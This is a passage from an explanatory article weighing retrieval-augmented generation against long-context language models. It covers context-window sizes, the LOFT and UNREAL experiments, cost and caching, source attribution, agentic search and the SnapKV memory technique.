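Many of these failures start when the retriever misses a document, so one possible remedy is to drop the retriever and give the model all the documents. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. According to TWIML AI's *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), the page for a podcast episode about tax software, many practitioners question whether they still need RAG as windows grow into the millions of tokens. The argument is that a separate search step is unnecessary because windows now hold very large texts and models can use whatever is in them.

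### How much fits in a window

The 2020 index held 21 million passages of about 100 words each, or 2.1 billion words. A one-million-token window holds roughly 750,000 words, so the index would fill about 2,800 windows. Counting tokens directly gives a similar figure. *UNREAL* (Kinderman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2026) used 21 million passages from the 2018 Wikipedia that averaged 140 tokens each, for a total of about 3 billion tokens, or 3,000 windows. Even the 10-million-token window that Meta advertised for Llama 4 Scout would hold only about 1/300 of those tokens.

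Company archives can be larger still. In *RAG is dead, long live RAG!*, Douwe Kiela measures them in terabytes or petabytes. At about six bytes a word, a terabyte of plain text would fill more than 200,000 million-token context windows, although images and duplicates probably take up much of a real archive.

Many useful collections are small, however. LightOn, a company that sells retrieval software, estimates in its post *RAG to Riches* that a 1,000-page knowledge base is around 600,000 tokens. That would fit in a single million-token window, as would a staff handbook or a novel. Collections like these don't need a search step just to make the text fit.

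### Text in the window is also grounding

A model's answer can depend on supplied text whether a company puts its whole handbook into the prompt or a retriever picks out one page. Retrieval researcher Ben Clavié makes this point in *I don’t use RAG, I just retrieve documents* (hamel.dev, 2025), where he counts even pasting text into a prompt by hand as a form of RAG.

An experiment at Google DeepMind confirmed that models rely on text supplied this way. In *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a whole collection of passages with each question, then removed the collection and asked again.

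| Dataset | Score with the collection | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.84 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| MuSiQue (questions that need several passages) | 0.55 | 0.10 |

When the researchers kept only the passages' titles and ID numbers in the prompt, the score on Natural Questions fell to 0.39, so most of the gain came from the passages themselves.

Both designs therefore ground the model in editable text outside its weights. The dispute is over how to select the relevant text, what resources that takes, and how easily a reader can trace a claim to its source.

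### Whole collections against a retriever

Lee and colleagues' experiment was part of LOFT, a set of tests for long-context models. LOFT's authors included Sebastian Riedel, Lewis's former supervisor, and three of the five researchers who wrote REALM, so people who had helped develop retrieval systems were now asking whether models still needed them.

For the comparison with RAG, the researchers built collections of up to 128,000 tokens from the passages that answered the test questions and others chosen at random. Gemini 1.5 Pro read either the whole collection or 40 passages chosen by Gecko, a specialised retriever. Its average scores across six datasets were almost equal, at 0.53 with the whole collection and 0.52 with the retrieved passages.

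The results varied by type of question, which the averages don't show. Having the model read everything worked better when it had to combine facts from several passages (0.55 against 0.45 on MuSiQue). The retrieval pipeline did better on questions with many correct answers (0.55 against 0.44 on QAMPARI), because Gecko was good at finding all the passages on a topic.

The test was small compared with real search. The Natural Questions collection held 883 passages, and most of the filler was random, so it was easier to ignore than text on nearly the same subject. The long-context model's scores dropped when the researchers enlarged the collections to a million tokens. In the retrieval tests, the model also did worse when the passage it needed was near the end of the collection.

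### Can models use a full window?

Later tests suggest this weakness persisted after the 2024 models. According to Glasp's *Context Rot, RAG, and Long Context*, the database company Chroma tested 18 leading models in July 2025 and found that accuracy fell as the input grew, sometimes by 30 to 50 percent well before the window was full.

Kinderman and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, made a more controlled comparison in October 2026. Their system, UNREAL, uses one language model both to select text and to answer. It splits the input into chunks, and the model turns each chunk into a set of vectors. A word-matching search supplies a few likely chunks as a first hint. The model reads these with the question and produces a set of query vectors. The score of a chunk is

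$$s = \sum_{a} \max_{b} \langle q_a, k_b \rangle$$

where $q_a$ is a query vector, $k_b$ is one of the chunk's vectors, and $\langle q_a, k_b \rangle$ is their inner product. Each query vector finds its best match within the chunk, and the system adds up these matches. The 2020 retriever had one vector for a whole passage, so a detail could easily get lost in it. UNREAL then gives the text of the best chunks to the same model, which writes the answer.

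Because the model stays the same, the researchers could compare its answers from the full input with those from a selection. On NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no keywords with the sentence that answers it, selection raised accuracy from 1.0 to 24.83 percent at 128,000 tokens. On LV-Eval, another set of questions about long texts, it raised the score from 49.97 to 54.66 percent at the longest setting. As the researchers passed more chunks to the model on NoLiMa, accuracy rose at first, then fell because the extra chunks distracted the model.

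These results count against the claim that a model can use whatever its window holds, but they have limits. Even with UNREAL, the model got about three-quarters of the NoLiMa questions wrong. The models tested were small enough to run on a single graphics processor, so the largest commercial models may handle long inputs better. On a third benchmark, HELMET, giving the model the whole input remained a strong method, though UNREAL scored higher. In all these tests the answer lay in a few chunks, which suits retrieval. Kinderman and colleagues acknowledge that selecting a few chunks can't solve a problem that draws on a large part of the input.

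Retrieval also remains far from perfect when the collection is too large for any window. The researchers searched all 21 million Wikipedia passages and gave the same model the top five:

| Text supplied | HotpotQA, exact answers | MuSiQue, exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 6.8% |
| Best separate retriever | 43.3% | 13.2% |
| UNREAL | 52.6% | 16.9% |
| Exactly the right passages | 64.3% | 47.5% |

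On MuSiQue, even UNREAL achieved only about a quarter of the improvement that perfect retrieval would bring. A supporter of long context could fairly call the retriever the weak point, but a context window can't replace it without holding 3 billion tokens that the model can use.

Other comparisons favour long context. *LongR* (2026) describes a model trained to consult evidence in its input as it reasons. The model had higher overall accuracy than a simple RAG system on LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long texts. The researchers suggest that retrieving passages similar to the question may leave out surrounding text needed to connect the evidence.

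The better method may therefore depend on the task. *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) summarises a 2025 benchmark, LaRA, which used novels, academic papers and reports. Long context did better at reasoning and comparison, while RAG was more reliable at detecting hallucinations and refusing to answer, both of which matter more for Lewis's case. *Route Before Retrieve* has the model choose between the two methods for each question.

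### Cost and speed

Even when a model can use the whole text, processing it takes time and money. Lee and colleagues estimated that running the full 128,000-token version of LOFT on Gemini 1.5 Pro cost $1,568, or about 45 cents a question. The typical wait was twelve seconds at that length and 100 seconds at a million tokens. Prices and speeds have changed since 2024, but in a standard model every token still attends to the tokens before it, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the computation needed for attention.

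The computation UNREAL needs grows in proportion to the length of the input. Kinderman and colleagues found that it needed less computation than reading the whole input once the input passed about 18,000 tokens, and that it started answering sooner from roughly 32,000. Below those respective lengths, the extra search step adds more computation and time than it saves.

LightOn's example assumes a business makes 1,000 requests a day. A model that reads all 600,000 tokens for each request would process 600 million tokens daily. If it read 20 retrieved passages of 140 tokens each instead, it would process 2.8 million, not counting the questions and the search.

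Caching narrows this gap. The model processes the collection once, stores the result and reuses it until the text changes, which in LightOn's example happens four times a month. Lee and colleagues found that placing the collection before the question, as caching requires, gave better answers than placing it after. For a small collection that rarely changes, a cached prompt may be the simpler choice. The stored result still takes up memory, though, and the model must read it for every token it generates.

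### Tracing a claim to its source

A second argument for retrieval concerns attribution. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that users can see each step of retrieval and check the original references, whereas generation from long context alone "remains a black box".

That overstates the difference, because a long-context system can also cite its sources by number. Lee and colleagues numbered every passage in the prompt, and in the retrieval tests the model answered with the numbers of the relevant ones. A list of retrieved passages also doesn't prove that the model used them, as the work on citation faithfulness showed.

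Retrieval gives a checker less to read. If a model gives a wrong answer after receiving ten passages, a person can read them all and check whether the right one was missing. With 1,000 pages, the person knows only that the evidence was somewhere among them. This matters at Sphere, the tax company in the TWIML AI episode, where every conclusion needs the correct legal citation and must withstand expert review.

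### Letting the model decide when to search

The 2020 system searched once for every input, whether or not it needed to. Kiela calls this "passive retrieval" in *RAG Inventor Talks Agents, Grounded AI, and Enterprise Impact*, an interview with the investment firm Madrona. In "active retrieval", the model decides whether to search, where to look and what to search for, and it can try again if the first results are poor. For example, it can answer "Hi, how are you?" without searching.

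Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code is a well-known example. According to LightOn's *RAG is Dead, Long Live RAG*, the tool searches files with grep, a decades-old program that finds exact strings of text, and needs no vector index. This works well for code, where names are consistent, but less well when a document and a question use different words for the same thing.

Some people cite Claude Code as proof that RAG is dead. Clavié replies that grep and web search are also retrieval, and that only the simple vector search popular in 2023 is becoming obsolete. His definition is reasonable, since Claude Code still fetches text from outside the model, but it is so broad that almost no system could count as evidence against RAG. It is more useful to ask whether repeated searching gives better answers than reading everything.

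There is little evidence on how long-context models compare with systems that search repeatedly. The LongR researchers' long-context model beat two such systems, AutoRefine and R-Search, but both used models with seven billion parameters, and the result comes from one benchmark. The researchers point out that these systems still depend on good queries, and that an early retrieval error can mislead later reasoning. Kinderman and colleagues left repeated search out of their comparison because UNREAL performs a single retrieval step.

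### Replacement or complement

Lee and colleagues wrote that long-context models had the "potential to supplant existing paradigms". Their best argument is simplicity. A RAG pipeline has to split documents, index them and rank the results, and a mistake at any stage carries through to the answer. A single model that reads everything avoids those mistakes and the work of maintaining several components. However, they cautioned that real applications may involve millions or even billions of documents.

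Kiela sees no need to choose between long context windows and retrieval. He argues that retrieval will always be necessary because company archives are too large for a window, models lose track of details in long inputs, and reading everything is slow and wasteful. In his example, a model without retrieval has to read a whole Harry Potter book to answer one question about it. But he also wants windows to be as long as possible, since longer windows leave room for more retrieved text. He told Madrona that summarising a document "is not a RAG problem" and calls for putting the whole text in the window. Kiela runs Contextual AI, which sells RAG systems, so he has a commercial interest in retrieval remaining necessary. The tests support him on large collections, but his example is weaker when many people ask about the same book, because a system can cache it.

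Husain and Clavié (2025), in *Stop Saying RAG Is Dead*, also base their argument on the cost of filling the window for every query. Kinderman and colleagues go further towards combining the two sides. They treat long context and RAG as the same operation because both select evidence for a question, though at different scales.

### Lewis and SnapKV

Lewis does not seem to have directly addressed in print whether long context can replace retrieval. The episode descriptions of his podcast interviews, such as Machine Learning Street Talk's *Patrick Lewis (Cohere)* (2024), don't mention the question, though he may have discussed it in the recordings. Cohere defended retrieval in a post called *RAG is here to stay*. Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs, lists cost, speed and traceable citations among the post's arguments. Plushcap credits the post to "Multiple Authors", so these arguments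 can be attributed to Cohere but not to Lewis.

*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a paper about long inputs, lists a Patrick Lewis as a co-author. He is probably the RAG author, who was working at Cohere at the time, since the researchers tested Cohere's Command-R model and used the company's internal benchmarks. However, dblp has a separate record for a Patrick Lewis at Cohere in Toronto, and the RAG author's record doesn't include *SnapKV*. That record gives only his earlier affiliations, so dblp may have split one person into two, but this is unconfirmed.

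SnapKV reduces the memory a model needs for a long prompt. As a model processes text, it stores vectors for every token in the key-value cache, which grows with the input. SnapKV finds the earlier tokens that receive the most attention from the last few tokens of the prompt, keeps the vectors for those tokens and their neighbours, and discards most of the rest. With 16,000 tokens of input, this made generation 3.6 times faster and memory use 8.2 times more efficient. The model still has to process the full prompt first, and the method can't help a model that handles long texts badly.

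The researchers also tried SnapKV in a full RAG pipeline, where it lowered accuracy by 2.1 percent. In a separate test with 200 documents in the prompt, it raised accuracy by 5.4 percent on average, possibly because it removed some noise from irrelevant documents. SnapKV reduces the computing resources needed for a long prompt, whether the prompt contains a whole book or search results. The researchers don't argue for either long contexts or retrieval, and Lewis's probable co-authorship isn't evidence that he prefers one of them.
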